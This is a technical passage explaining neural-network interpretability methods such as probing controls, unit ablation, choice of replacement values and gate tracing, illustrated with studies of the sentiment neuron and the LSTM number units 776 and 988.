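In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), comparing accuracy on real and random tags gave a misleading result. The paper's prompt-based probe reached 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. By this measure, it would be the least selective probe tested, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that random labels leave nothing in the representation for a probe to use. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits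 needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the recorded states. Memorising labels word by word takes many bits, even if the finished probe is accurate.

In a recurrent network, the control should often target position instead of word identity, because a rough position in the sequence can usually be estimated from the state. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this with transformers. Its probes predict whether copying a state into another run will succeed, and copying succeeds more often with states from early positions. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so a probe can't beat it using position alone. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

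### Encoded information and used information

Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found that models encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require. In synthetic tests, probes recovered such properties well above chance even when those properties were random noise in the training data.

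Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, applied this distinction to rankings of units. They compared three rankings of the 768 units in a layer of multilingual BERT. The first used the weights of a linear probe. The second used a Gaussian probe, which models the units' values as bell curves and adds the most helpful unit at each step. The third, called Probeless, sorted units by the difference between their average values for each label.

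Researchers usually judge a ranking by training a probe on its top units. Antverg and Belinkov separated the effect of the ranking from that of the probe by testing each probe with every ranking, including reversed and random ones. In nearly half of 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer, good rankings beat random ones and random ones beat reversed ones, as expected. In the rest, the choice of probe could matter more than the ranking. Sometimes the Gaussian probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the linear probe did with the units it ranked highest. The Gaussian probe was also less selective, so part of its accuracy came from memorising words.

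A random baseline shows the same weakness. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) trained probes on parts of speech in BERT. Probes on 30 units chosen at random from a layer averaged 81% accuracy, compared with 95% for the best ranking. With 100 units, the figures were 92% and 98%. They proposed judging a ranking by its agreement with other rankings instead. Probeless agreed most with the rest, sharing up to 66% of its top units with the elastic-net ranking, while the L2 ranking shared at most 29% with any other method. As Fan and colleagues acknowledge, a better method can score lower than several similar ones that agree with each other. Agreement also can't show that the model uses the units, since all the methods measure only what the units encode.

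To test use, Antverg and Belinkov changed the top units and let the rest of the model run. They shifted each unit towards its average for the other label, with larger steps for higher-ranked units, and counted how often the predicted word changed only in the intended way, such as "makes" becoming "made". The table gives this share for the last layer, at the point where changing more units stopped helping:

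| Property | Linear ranking | Gaussian ranking | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60 units) | 41% (120 units) | 46% (30 units) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150 units) | 16% (140 units) | 40% (80 units) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130 units) | 16% (110 units) | 35% (60 units) |

The Gaussian ranking did worst here, although its probe was often the most accurate. This supports the claim that the information a network encodes differs from the information it uses. The success of Probeless is harder to interpret, because the intervention moves each unit in proportion to the difference between its averages. Probeless ranks units by that same difference, so its top units are moved the most. A fairer comparison would move every set of units by the same total amount.

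The interpretation also depends on which model receives the changed values. Blicharz and Grunwald replaced their selected coordinates with values from a text of the other class, but fed the result to a separate probe that takes all 9,216 coordinates as input, rather than back into BERT. Replacing human-text values with AI-text values flipped 1% to 8% of the probe's decisions, at least ten times as many as for random sets of the same size. Setting the coordinates to their averages lowered accuracy by about 0.1 points or less for five of the six language models. These results describe how the probe uses BERT's coordinates, and BERT itself could behave entirely differently.

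### Competing accounts of nested arithmetic

Probes can also test a hypothesis about how a network carries out its whole computation. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) did this in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*. They trained GRUs with 15 units to read expressions such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) one symbol at a time and output the answer.

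Hupkes and colleagues began by plotting every unit of the best network. Two units changed sharply whenever the network should have switched from adding to subtracting, but one of them had almost no weight to the output. The tenth unit looked as if it might track the scope of a minus sign, the part of the expression that the minus applies to. They treated this only as a clue, because a few plots can't establish what a unit does across thousands of expressions, and plots of single units don't show information stored across several units.

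They then wrote two procedures that would solve the task. The recursive procedure works out each bracket separately and stores the unfinished outer results. The cumulative procedure keeps one running total and remembers whether to add or subtract the next number. After the 3 in the expression above, the network's state would hold 2 − 3 = −1 if it followed the recursive procedure, and 5 − 2 + 3 = 6 if it followed the cumulative one. For each procedure, Hupkes and colleagues trained a linear probe, which they call a diagnostic classifier, to predict the whole series of intermediate values from the 15 units.

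On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.95 for the cumulative procedure and 0.52 for the recursive one. A probe also predicted whether the network should be adding or subtracting, with at least 98% accuracy for expressions of up to five numbers and 93% for nine. The network seems unlikely to use the recursive procedure, though a linear probe would miss intermediate results stored in a nonlinear form.

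The cumulative account doesn't fit perfectly either. In an expression such as (1 − (2 − (3 − 4))), all the brackets close at the end, so the procedure never has to retrieve an earlier sign. These expressions should therefore be easy, but the probes did poorly on them. The predicted totals also changed a little at every symbol, while the procedure's total changes only when it reads a number. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network roughly approximates the cumulative procedure.

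None of this tested the tenth unit by itself, because the probes took all 15 units as input. A direct test would fit a probe to that unit alone, using expressions where a number can be within the scope of a minus without being subtracted. In 5 − (2 − 3), for example, the 3 is within the scope of the first minus, but it must be added to the running total.

### The sentiment neuron

The best-known unit found with a sparse probe comes from Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a multiplicative LSTM (a variant whose recurrent weights depend on the current input) with one layer of 4,096 units to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then ran labelled reviews through the network, recorded tanh(c) for every unit at the end of each review, and trained a logistic regression on these values to separate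 positive from negative reviews.

Radford and colleagues used an L1 penalty because it worked better when there were few labelled examples. This suggested that most units were irrelevant, and when they inspected the weights, one unit stood out. On IMDB film reviews, its final values formed two clear groups, one for each label. A simple threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a probe on all 4,096 units. They concluded that the unit represents almost all the information about sentiment that the model retains.

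They also tested whether the unit affects the text the model generates. Fixing its value at +1 throughout produced positive reviews, and fixing it at −1 produced mostly negative ones, though some of these included positive sentences such as "Great little item." They showed only a handful of random samples, and they did not score them or compare the unit with others. Still, this test goes beyond the probe because it changed the language model itself. *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) later used the same method to control the sentiment of fake reviews.

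Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, questioned how much depends on this unit. Using the original network's weights, they trained new classifiers with and without it on four datasets: SST and MR (short film reviews), CR (customer reviews) and IMDB. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Units available to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
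| All | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the unit lowers accuracy by at most 0.66 percentage points. The slight gain on SST is about two sentences in a test set of some 1,800, so it isn't evidence that the unit does harm. Using the unit alone lowers accuracy more on short texts than on IMDB. On SST, the error rate rises from 8.2% to 11.5%, so "almost all the information" is an overstatement there.

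Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on SST, each with 100 randomly chosen units, and most beat the sentiment neuron. Any given set of 100 has only a 2.4% chance of including that neuron, so other units in the layer must also carry plenty of information about sentiment. A single unit that comes close to the performance of a hundred others is still remarkable, but they did find other single units that rivalled it on SST.

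The language model may still use the sentiment neuron despite these results. Donnelly and Roegiest deleted a column from a table of values recorded after the network had run, so the network's own unit, weights and predictions stayed the same. In the version of the earlier toy network where only unit A had any weight on the verb, a probe trained without A could still read the number from B, even though the model's choice would depend entirely on A. The retrained classifiers show that sentiment can be read from many places, which is compatible with the steering result. Testing whether the model depends on the unit would require removing it while the model is running and measuring the effect on the text it predicts.

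In their last experiment, they tested how easily the end of a text sways the classifier by appending "Wonderful" or "Terrible" to every test example, whatever its label. On SST, accuracy fell from 91.76% to 52.17% with the positive word, close to what a classifier would get by calling everything positive, and to 72.16% with the negative word. Adding one word barely changed accuracy on the much longer IMDB reviews, but adding ten words lowered it to 50% with the positive word and 53% with the negative one. A classifier that used each unit's average over the whole text stayed at about 89% accuracy on SST with either word.

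The classifier in this test read all 4,096 units, so we can't attribute the result to the sentiment neuron. But the result fits Radford and colleagues' description of that unit as a running estimate of *local* sentiment. A unit that follows the latest opinion, like one that follows the latest noun, could score well on ordinary reviews without storing the review's overall sentiment. Recording the sentiment neuron's value just before and after the added word would show whether it follows the latest opinion.

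## Ablating units one at a time and in groups

Ablation replaces a unit's value while the network is running, so every later computation uses the replacement. The test by Donnelly and Roegiest, by contrast, left the network itself intact.

### The procedure

1. Run the intact network on every condition, and record its accuracy and the log ratio between the correct and incorrect verb forms.
2. Replace one unit's value with an uninformative one, such as zero, at every step of every sentence.
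3. Rerun every condition, including those the unit should not affect.
4. Restore the unit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for all the other units, then rank the units by how much performance dropped.
6. Ablate the top two units together, then the top three, and so on.

Step 4 is easy to get wrong. A convenient way to zero a unit is to set the weights that multiply its hidden state to zero, but if the code doesn't restore them afterward, the unit stays ablated during later tests.

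The scan in steps 2 to 5 takes little compute for a small LSTM. The prepositional-phrase task has four conditions of 600 sentences, so scanning 1,300 units requires about 3.1 million short sentences. Testing every pair of units would take 844,350 ablations and two billion sentences. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues avoided this by taking groups of one to ten units from the top of the single-unit ranking.

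They also used a graded score, which is the probability of the correct verb form divided by the summed probabilities of both forms. Like the log ratio, it can reveal a unit whose removal the rest of the network barely compensates for.

As with candidates from traces, the final measurement needs new sentences, on which the largest drops tend to shrink.

### What zeroing leaves running

An LSTM unit has two values that a researcher could set to zero, the hidden state h and the cell state c. If the replacement is zero at every step, the choice makes no difference to the rest of the network. Other units and the output receive only h, and a cell state of zero gives h = o·tanh(0) = 0. Lakretz and colleagues write only that they fixed each unit's "activation" to zero, but their results would be the same either way. The choice does matter for a single step:

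| Intervention | What it removes | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| h = 0 at every step | All of the unit's influence on other units and the output | The unit still writes to its cell state, but nothing else receives it |
| h = 0 at one step | The unit's influence from that step | The cell state, so the stored value can reappear at the next step |
| c = 0 at one step | Everything the unit has stored so far, and its output at that step | The gates, so the unit can store something new |
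| Forget gate = 0 at every step | The unit's memory | The unit's response to the current word |

Suppose a unit stores the subject's number in its cell state c and keeps its output gate shut until just before the verb. In "the boy near the cars greets", zeroing the unit's hidden state h at "near" does almost nothing, because h is already close to zero there. Zeroing c at "near" erases the number. Zeroing h at "cars" can also produce the wrong verb, although c still holds the number. Ablating the unit at every step can't separate the effect of storing the number from the effect of releasing it.

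When the replacement value isn't zero, replacing h and replacing c have different effects, even if the replacement is made at every step. If c is fixed at its average value, h still varies with the output gate. A gate that opens wider after plural subjects would then still pass on the subject's number, so replacing h is safer.

In a GRU, h is both the memory and the output, so zeroing it at one step erases the stored value and also hides it from the other units. Separating these effects requires two copies of the value. The unit carries one forward in the term z·h_(t−1), and everything else receives the other. Zeroing only the second copy hides the value without erasing it, as zeroing h does in an LSTM.

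Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) traced the influence of a subject's grammatical number on the verb along separate paths through an LSTM's gates and units. Zeroing a unit's h, even at the right time, cuts every path that leaves the unit, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show whether the number information went straight to the output or passed through other units' gates.

### Choosing the replacement value

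Zero is a convenient replacement value, but it isn't always neutral. For example, an invented unit might have h = −0.8 after a singular subject and h = 0 after a plural one, just before the verb. If the log ratio of the singular verb's probability to the plural verb's is −2 − 5h, it equals +2 after a singular subject and −2 after a plural one, so the intact network always gives the correct verb the higher probability.

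If we set h to zero, the log ratio is −2 in every sentence, the same as after a plural subject. The network then always picks the plural verb, which harms only sentences with singular subjects. But the unit distinguishes singular from plural, and replacing h with −0.8 would harm only sentences with plural subjects. The table compares the usual replacements on equal numbers of singular and plural sentences. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the correct verb's probability, computed over only the two verb forms.

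| Replacement for h | Singular subject | Plural subject | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Correct | Correct | 0.13 |
| Zero | Wrong | Correct | 1.13 |
| Mean (−0.4) | No preference | No preference | 0.69 |
| Value from a random sentence | Correct half the time | Correct half the time | 1.13 |
| Optimal constant (−0.4) | No preference | No preference | 0.69 |

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage from ablation. Deletion removes information that the network needs. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which makes the network process the input as if it were a different one or puts the network into a state that did not occur in training. Setting the invented unit to zero raises the average loss by 1.00, while setting it to its mean raises the loss by 0.57. Both remove all the information about number, so the extra 0.43 from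 zeroing is due to spoofing.

Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that gives the lowest average loss. Provably, no other replacement that is independent of the input can give a lower average loss, because a random replacement amounts to a mixture of constants, and the average over a mixture can't be better than its best member. Finding this constant for a large component requires an optimisation procedure. For one LSTM unit, whose output h lies between −1 and 1, trying 21 evenly spaced values on a separate set of sentences would be enough.

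Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, a transformer, using a task that requires choosing the right name to complete a sentence. They ablated attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, which are much larger than single units. For the median component, optimal ablation raised the loss by 11.1% as much as zeroing did, 33.0% as much as substituting the mean, and 17.7% as much as substituting values from random inputs. Most of the increase in loss under the standard methods on this task was therefore due to spoofing. Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation also has a weakness, because the best constant may bring into use a mechanism that the intact network did not rely on.

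The mean also depends on which values are averaged. If every test sentence has a singular subject, the invented unit's mean is −0.8, and replacing its value with the mean changes nothing. The average should cover singular and plural subjects equally. For storing units, it makes sense to average separately at each aligned step, which removes the subject's number but preserves the normal timing. This would fail for a counting unit. If all sequences reach a count of seven at step seven, the average at that step still encodes seven, so the average has to run over all steps.

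Zeroing a unit can harm performance on only one grammatical number even when the unit carries no information about number. Suppose a unit has the value 0.5 in every sentence and its output weights favour plural verbs. Zeroing it removes a constant bias towards plural verbs, so the network fails on difficult sentences with plural subjects and does better on difficult sentences with singular subjects. Replacing the unit's value with its mean has no effect, because the mean is also 0.5. Mean replacement is therefore a useful second test for any unit that zeroing picks out.

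### Units 776 and 988

Lakretz and colleagues zeroed each of the 1,300 units in their English LSTM, one at a time. Zeroing either of two units in the second layer consistently reduced accuracy to around chance when an intervening noun conflicted with the subject. No other unit had this effect. The table shows accuracy in percent, with a dash where it fell by less than 10 points, if at all.

| Condition | Intact | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
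|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, singular subject | 100 | – | – |
| Simple, plural subject | 100 | – | – |
| Two joined adverbs, singular subject | 98.7 | – | 82 |
| Two joined adverbs, plural subject | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| Singular subject, singular noun | 99.2 | – | – |
| Singular subject, plural noun | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| Plural subject, plural noun | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| Plural subject, singular noun | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
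| Linzen corpus (mixed sentences) | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

Ablating unit 776 removes all of the network's accuracy advantage over chance (50%) when a plural subject is followed by a singular noun. Ablating unit 988 removes 89% of that advantage when a singular subject is followed by a plural noun. Lakretz and colleagues call unit 776 the plural unit and unit 988 the singular unit, and refer to both as long-range number units.

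The opposite patterns are better evidence of specific roles than either drop alone. Of the four conditions with a second noun, the intact network is least accurate on singular subjects followed by plural nouns, so general damage should show up there first. But removing unit 776 lowered accuracy by less than 10 points in that condition and by 44 points on plural subjects followed by singular nouns.

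The names still depend partly on the choice of zero as the replacement value. Unit 988's cell state is below −1 just before the verb when the subject is singular, and the later paper by Lakretz's group describes both units as "uni-polar", meaning that each signals one number. Like the invented unit, 988 therefore changes little when a researcher zeroes it after a plural subject. Replacing its value with one midway between its singular and plural values might harm performance on both kinds of sentence.

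A network with accuracy near 50% could be confidently right on half the sentences and confidently wrong on the rest, so the score alone doesn't show that it is guessing on each one. In sentences like "the boys near Pat greet", ablating unit 776 lowered accuracy from 68.9% to 39.9%. This is below chance, so the remaining units favoured the singular verb in most of these sentences. That counts against the explanation that the damaged network falls back on plural verbs because they are more common in English.

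The units matter when the subject is far from the verb, as well as when a noun between them differs from the subject in number. On sentences like "The boy openly and deliberately greets the guy", which have no noun between subject and verb, removing unit 988 lowered accuracy by 17 points, and removing unit 776 lowered it by 20 points when the subject was plural. Accuracy on simple sentences and on sentences with one or two plain adverbs never fell by as much as 10 points in any condition.

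On the mixed corpus from Linzen and colleagues, ablating unit 776 still had a clear effect, but ablating unit 988 did not. Averaging can easily hide a unit's effect. If a tenth of the sentences have a singular subject followed by a plural noun, a 33-point drop on those sentences lowers the overall score by just 3.3 points. Averaging doesn't explain why the effect of unit 776 still showed, and the paper reports only one figure for the whole corpus. Lakretz and colleagues take the corpus result as a reason to use constructed sentences, and it is a good reason, because a search on the corpus alone would have missed unit 988.

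### How backup units hide a role

The network also needs the subject's number in simple sentences, so its resistance to damage on them suggests that other units carry the number too. To check this, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear probe to read the number from the network's state at the subject, leaving out units 776 and 988. They then applied the probe to every word of sentences in which the second noun conflicted with the subject. Its AUC stayed fairly high up to the second "the", then dropped to zero around the second noun. An AUC of zero means that the probe ranked every sentence the wrong way round, because the remaining units had switched to the number of the latest noun. If the number had simply become unreadable, the AUC would have been 0.5.

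Lakretz and colleagues identified ten such short-range units in the second layer. Like the long-range units, each has clearly different output weights to singular and plural verb forms. A probe on any one of them could decode the subject's number while the network was processing the subject (AUC above 0.9), but its predictions reversed at a noun that differed from the subject in number.

Zeroing single units had not harmed the easier tasks, so Lakretz and colleagues zeroed all ten short-range units together, and then all ten plus the two long-range units. In every easier task, zeroing either group lowered accuracy significantly more than zeroing random groups of the same size (p < 0.01), meaning that fewer than ten of 1,000 random groups did as much damage as the chosen one. The paper doesn't give the size of the drops, so the ten units may be responsible for most of the performance on easy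 sentences or for only a modest part of it. The long-range units were almost always right even when the network chose the wrong verb, and Lakretz and colleagues suggest that interference from the short-range units causes some of these errors.

A top-k search could easily have missed this group, because units that can replace one another each have a small effect alone and may all rank low. Two units that share a feature equally may both score zero. A partial remedy is to keep the highest-ranked unit ablated, scan the other 1,299 again, and add whichever unit causes the largest further drop. This finds backups for units already ablated, but not pairs in which neither unit has any effect until the other is gone. Candidates for those pairs have to come from another source, such as probes or the output weights that Lakretz and colleagues used.

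A tiny effect from ablating one unit is therefore hard to interpret without also ablating units as a group. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) studied a transformer unit that distinguishes function words such as "the" from content words. Ablating the unit changed the next-word loss by less than 0.001. The paper attributes this to redundancy and recommends simultaneously removing the feature from all the units that carry it.

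Dropout sets random units to zero during training. Li and Janson point out that the network therefore learns to treat zero as a sign of missing information, which reduces spoofing. But dropout also encourages backups, because the network learns to spread the same computation across several units, and each unit then appears less important. In LSTMs, dropout often applies only to values that go up to the next layer or the output. The output layer may then be adapted to zeroed units, while the gates that receive h at the next step are not.

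Ablating a unit while keeping all the other weights fixed tests whether a particular trained LSTM depends on it. Retraining the network without the unit does not test this, since training can build a replacement that the original network lacked. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) compared the two methods in models that label sequences. In those that normalise activations with statistics pooled along the sequence, the effects of ablation and retraining differed by roughly a factor of ten, because removing a component also cut a path that it shared with others.

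### How large a drop has to be

Ablating 1,300 units one at a time always produces a largest drop in accuracy, even if no unit has a special role. A common way to set a cutoff is to compute a z-score for each unit by subtracting the average change in accuracy over all units from that unit's change and dividing by the standard deviation. If the changes followed a normal distribution, a cutoff of −3 would flag 0.135% of units by chance. That is about 1.8 of 1,300 units, close to the number that Lakretz and colleagues found. Across their 18 constructed conditions, the same cutoff would produce about 32 false alarms. For a single condition, keeping the chance of any false alarm below 5% requires a cutoff of about −3.95.

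In practice, the changes are rarely normally distributed, because a few units have much larger effects than the rest. These large effects also inflate the standard deviation and hide smaller ones. Suppose the changes for 1,299 units have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and one more unit causes a 44-point drop. The standard deviation over all 1,300 is then 1.3 points. A unit that causes a 3-point drop, six times the original standard deviation, has a z-score of only −2.2. Calculating the standard deviation without the extreme units avoids this.

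The identification of units 776 and 988 doesn't depend on the exact choice of threshold. Lakretz and colleagues reported drops of at least 10 points, and ablating either unit caused larger drops in several tasks, always with the same subject number for a given unit. The best check for a weaker candidate is a second test using nouns and verbs reserved for confirmation.

### Random and damage-matched controls

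For a single unit, the rest of the scan serves as the control. A group needs comparison with random groups of the same size, and the comparison becomes less informative as the groups grow. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, tested this in seven transformer language models on 67 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they used half of the sentence pairs to select the units whose activation magnitudes differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They ablated these units and measured accuracy on the other half. The table shows the average drop in percentage points:

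| Units ablated | Replacement | Selected units | Random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Zero | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1% | Zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| 5% | Zero | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |
| 1% | Shared mean | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

When 0.5% of the units were ablated, the selected units did 5.5 times as much damage as random ones. The ratio fell to 4.5 at 1% and to 1.2 at 5%. Ablating 5% of the units probably disrupts the models so broadly that the choice of units hardly matters. Larger random groups are also more likely to include relevant units. In the 1,300-unit LSTM, a random group of ten has a 1.5% chance of containing unit 776 or 988, but for a group of 65 the chance is nearly 10%.

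The last row shows that the choice of replacement value can weaken a comparison. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used one mean for all units in all layers, which some units may never take. Compared with zeroing, this more than tripled the damage from ablating random units but barely changed the damage from ablating selected units. A separate mean for each unit would be a fairer test. The averages also combine very different results from individual models. Zeroing the selected 1% lowered Gemma's score by 20.91 points and DeepSeek's by only 0.76.

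Random control groups should match the selected group in more than size. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) ablated 2,672 transformer neurons that had counterparts in another model, and used five random control groups, each with as many neurons in every layer as the ablated group. Lakretz and colleagues describe their random groups only as equal in size. The ten short-range units are all in the second layer, which feeds the output directly, so a stricter control would use only second-layer units, preferably with similarly large output weights.

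Even with these controls, a group may be more important for everything the network does. General damage can look like the loss of a specific role because it causes errors in difficult sentences first. Suppose the log ratio in favour of the correct verb is 4 in simple sentences and 0.8 in sentences with an attractor. After an ablation that lowers both by 1, the network still prefers the correct verb in simple sentences but prefers the wrong one in sentences with an attractor. The network appears to have lost its long-distance memory, although the log ratio fell by the same amount in both cases.

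A damage-matched control addresses this by comparing groups of units whose ablation does equal harm to general performance. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) applied this control to three transformers in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*. They selected the 1% of neurons in each layer whose values had the most unusual distribution and set only the negative values to zero. This raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. They had to alter 20% to 50% of each layer to get the same rise from the neurons with the least unusual distributions. Only the change to the selected 1% caused large drops on two grammar benchmarks, including Marvin and Linzen's. This is strong evidence that the harm to grammar was not just a by-product of worse prediction, although mild changes to many neurons may differ from severe changes to a few in other ways too.

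The same control would work for unit 776. One would measure the LSTM's perplexity without the unit, find groups of other units whose removal raises perplexity by the same amount, and compare the effects on agreement. Ideally, some groups would contain units with large output weights to verbs, since such units could shift the choice of verb form without storing the subject's number.

### Units specialised for particular labels

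Xin, Lin and Yu (2019), in *What Part of the Neural Network Does This?*, used ablation to test a ranking of units by their direct contribution to an output. Their 50-unit LSTM read news text and gave each word one of nine labels. B-PER, for example, marks the first word of a person's name and I-PER any later word of it. Other labels mark locations (LOC), organisations (ORG) and miscellaneous names (MISC), and O marks words outside any name. For unit i and label j, they defined sensitivity as:

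```
s_ij = average of W_ij·h_i over words the model labels j
       − average of W_ij·h_i over all other words
```

W_ij is the output weight from the unit to the label. A high sensitivity means the unit raises a label's score mainly when the model predicts that label. Unit 10 had a sensitivity of 1.05 for B-MISC and no more than 0.18 for any other label. Unit 17 had high sensitivities for both B-LOC (1.17) and I-MISC (1.29). Unit 7's sensitivity didn't exceed 0.10 for any label.

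Xin and colleagues calculated the rankings on one dataset and tested them on another. Starting with the most sensitive unit for a label, they set h to zero for more and more units, up to about half of the layer. They did this for four labels, and each time accuracy on the chosen label fell much faster than on the others. Overall accuracy stayed nearly the same, but most words in news text are not names, so a network can lose a whole category of names with little effect on its total score.

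The rankings for different labels also act as controls for each other. Removing units in the order ranked for B-PER mainly harmed B-PER, and the same was true for B-MISC. If the removals only caused general damage, the label harmed most would not depend on which ranking was used. The effects were less separate where rankings overlapped. Unit 38 ranked seventh for B-LOC and fourth for I-ORG, and when Xin and colleagues removed it in the B-LOC sequence, accuracy fell on both labels.

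These roles are less concentrated than those of units 776 and 988, since several units contribute to each label. Sensitivity includes only a unit's direct effect on the output, so a unit that works mainly by opening other units' gates would rank low. Zeroing its h would also remove its influence on those gates, so ablating all 50 units one at a time could reveal it.

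## Tracing how one unit controls another's gates

Ablation can show that a network needs a unit, but not how the unit works. The English LSTM fails on plural subjects followed by singular nouns when unit 776 is removed, but this doesn't explain how the subject's number gets into the unit, why a later noun doesn't overwrite it, or how it reaches the verb. Answering these questions requires looking at the weights, which set how strongly each unit affects every gate, candidate and output word.

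### Reading a unit's weights

An LSTM unit has four sets of incoming weights, one for each gate and one for the candidate. For a second-layer unit in the English network, each set contains 650 weights from the first layer and 650 from the second layer's previous state, so the unit has 5,200 incoming weights in total. One second-layer unit therefore acts on another through four recurrent weights, which can differ in sign. PyTorch stacks the four sets in one matrix, in the order input gate, forget gate, candidate, output gate. In a layer of 650 units, the weight from unit b to the forget gate of unit a is in row 650 + a, column b.

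A second-layer unit also has an outgoing weight to each of the 50,000 words. The log ratio between two verb forms is a plain sum over the layer's units, where v is an output weight and b a bias:

```
log [p(greets) / p(greet)] = Σ_j h_j·(v_j,greets − v_j,greet) + b_greets − b_greet
```

Each term in the sum is one unit's direct contribution to the choice of verb.

A large weight has little effect if the sending unit's value is near zero. A weight of 3 from a unit with a value of 0.02 contributes 0.06, while a weight of 0.5 from a unit at 0.9 contributes 0.45. In the English network, Lakretz and colleagues therefore multiplied each weight into a gate by the sending unit's maximum activity on the prepositional-phrase sentences. In an Italian LSTM, they scaled the output weights of the ten units whose removal did the most harm when a singular noun followed a plural subject, using each unit's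 mean activity one step before the verb. Only the top four clearly separated singular from plural verb forms.

A unit's maximum activity shows how strongly it can affect a gate, but not when. Its mean activity at a single step is specific to that step, but it can average to zero if the unit is positive after plural subjects and negative after singular ones, so each condition needs its own mean. The safest option is to multiply weight by activity at every step and plot how each contribution to the gate changes over time.

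### The gates of the number units

For "the boy near the cars greets", the sequence that Lakretz and colleagues predicted for a unit that stores a singular subject is:

| Word | Input gate | Forget gate | Output gate | Cell state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | Open | Shut, to clear old content | No prediction | Takes the value for "singular" |
| near, the | Shut | Open | No prediction | Holds |
| cars | Shut | Open | Open | Holds, and reaches the output |

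If the subject is plural, the input gate of this unit should stay shut at the subject too, so that the unit stores nothing.

The average traces of unit 988 largely follow this plan. Unit 776 behaves the same way, except that its input gate opens for plural subjects. The one departure from the plan is at the word after the subject, where the input gate is lower than at the subject but not yet shut. Lakretz and colleagues speculate, but did not test, that this delay helps with compound nouns. In "the car doors", for instance, the network needs to store the number of the second noun, which comes right after the first.

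The output weights are the last link between the stored value and the verb. Unit 988 has a negative value after a singular subject and, as expected, its weights to singular verb forms are also negative. With made-up numbers, if h is −0.7 and the weights are −1 for "greets" and +1 for "greet", the unit adds 1.4 to the log ratio in favour of "greets". Unit 776 has the opposite pattern. The weights of two arbitrary second-layer units, 651 and 1300, did not separate singular from plural verbs.

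### Looking for units that follow sentence structure

The traces show when the gates open and shut, but not what controls them. A storage unit has to hold its value until the right verb arrives, however many nouns and other verbs come first, so something in the network should reflect the structure of the sentence. Lakretz and colleagues used syntactic depth, the number of phrases open at a given word, as a proxy for that structure. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the depth is six at "teachers" and two at "are".

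Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear regression with an L2 penalty to predict depth from the hidden states of all units, using 4,033 words from the sentences in which they had balanced depth against position. The regression accounted for 85% of the variation in depth on held-out data (R² = 0.85), and adding word frequency made almost no difference. The regression weights had a mean close to zero and a standard deviation of 0.079. The researchers kept only units with weights more than three standard deviations from the mean, beyond about ±0.24, and call these syntax units.

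Correlations between units can inflate a regression weight, so they also zeroed all the syntax units together and compared the damage with that from 1,000 random groups of the same size:

| Test | p |
|---|---|
| Singular subject, plural noun | < 0.001 |
| Plural subject, singular noun | 0.052 |
| Singular subject, plural noun, adverb | 0.011 |
| Plural subject, singular noun, adverb | 0.034 |
| Linzen corpus | 0.024 |

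All five effects are in the same direction, but only the first would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for running five tests. The paper doesn't report how large these drops are, so the syntax units could be essential to agreement or merely helpful.

One of the syntax units, unit 1150, had an unusually clear trace. Its cell state increases from the subject to the verb and drops abruptly right after. The pattern holds when a relative clause puts another verb between the two, and even when two nouns and two verbs intervene. The other syntax units had no easily readable trace and no clear connections to the number units.

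Unit 1150's trace fits a simpler description, that the unit marks whether the main verb is still to come, so it probably doesn't measure depth itself. Depth also tends to fall sharply at the main verb, as in the example above, so a regression on depth would pick out such a unit even if it didn't measure depth.

### From unit 1150 to the number units

For each gate of each number unit, Lakretz and colleagues collected all the recurrent weights into it, scaled by activity, and calculated how many standard deviations each was from the mean. The z-scores for unit 1150 were:

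| Receiving unit | To the forget gate | To the input gate |
|---|---|---|
| 776 (plural) | 8.1 | −16.2 |
| 988 (singular) | 11.2 | −7.2 |

The effect of these signs follows from the LSTM equations. Let a_f and a_i stand for everything else that enters the two gates:

```
f_t = σ(a_f + u_f·h_1150)        u_f > 0
i_t = σ(a_i + u_i·h_1150)        u_i < 0
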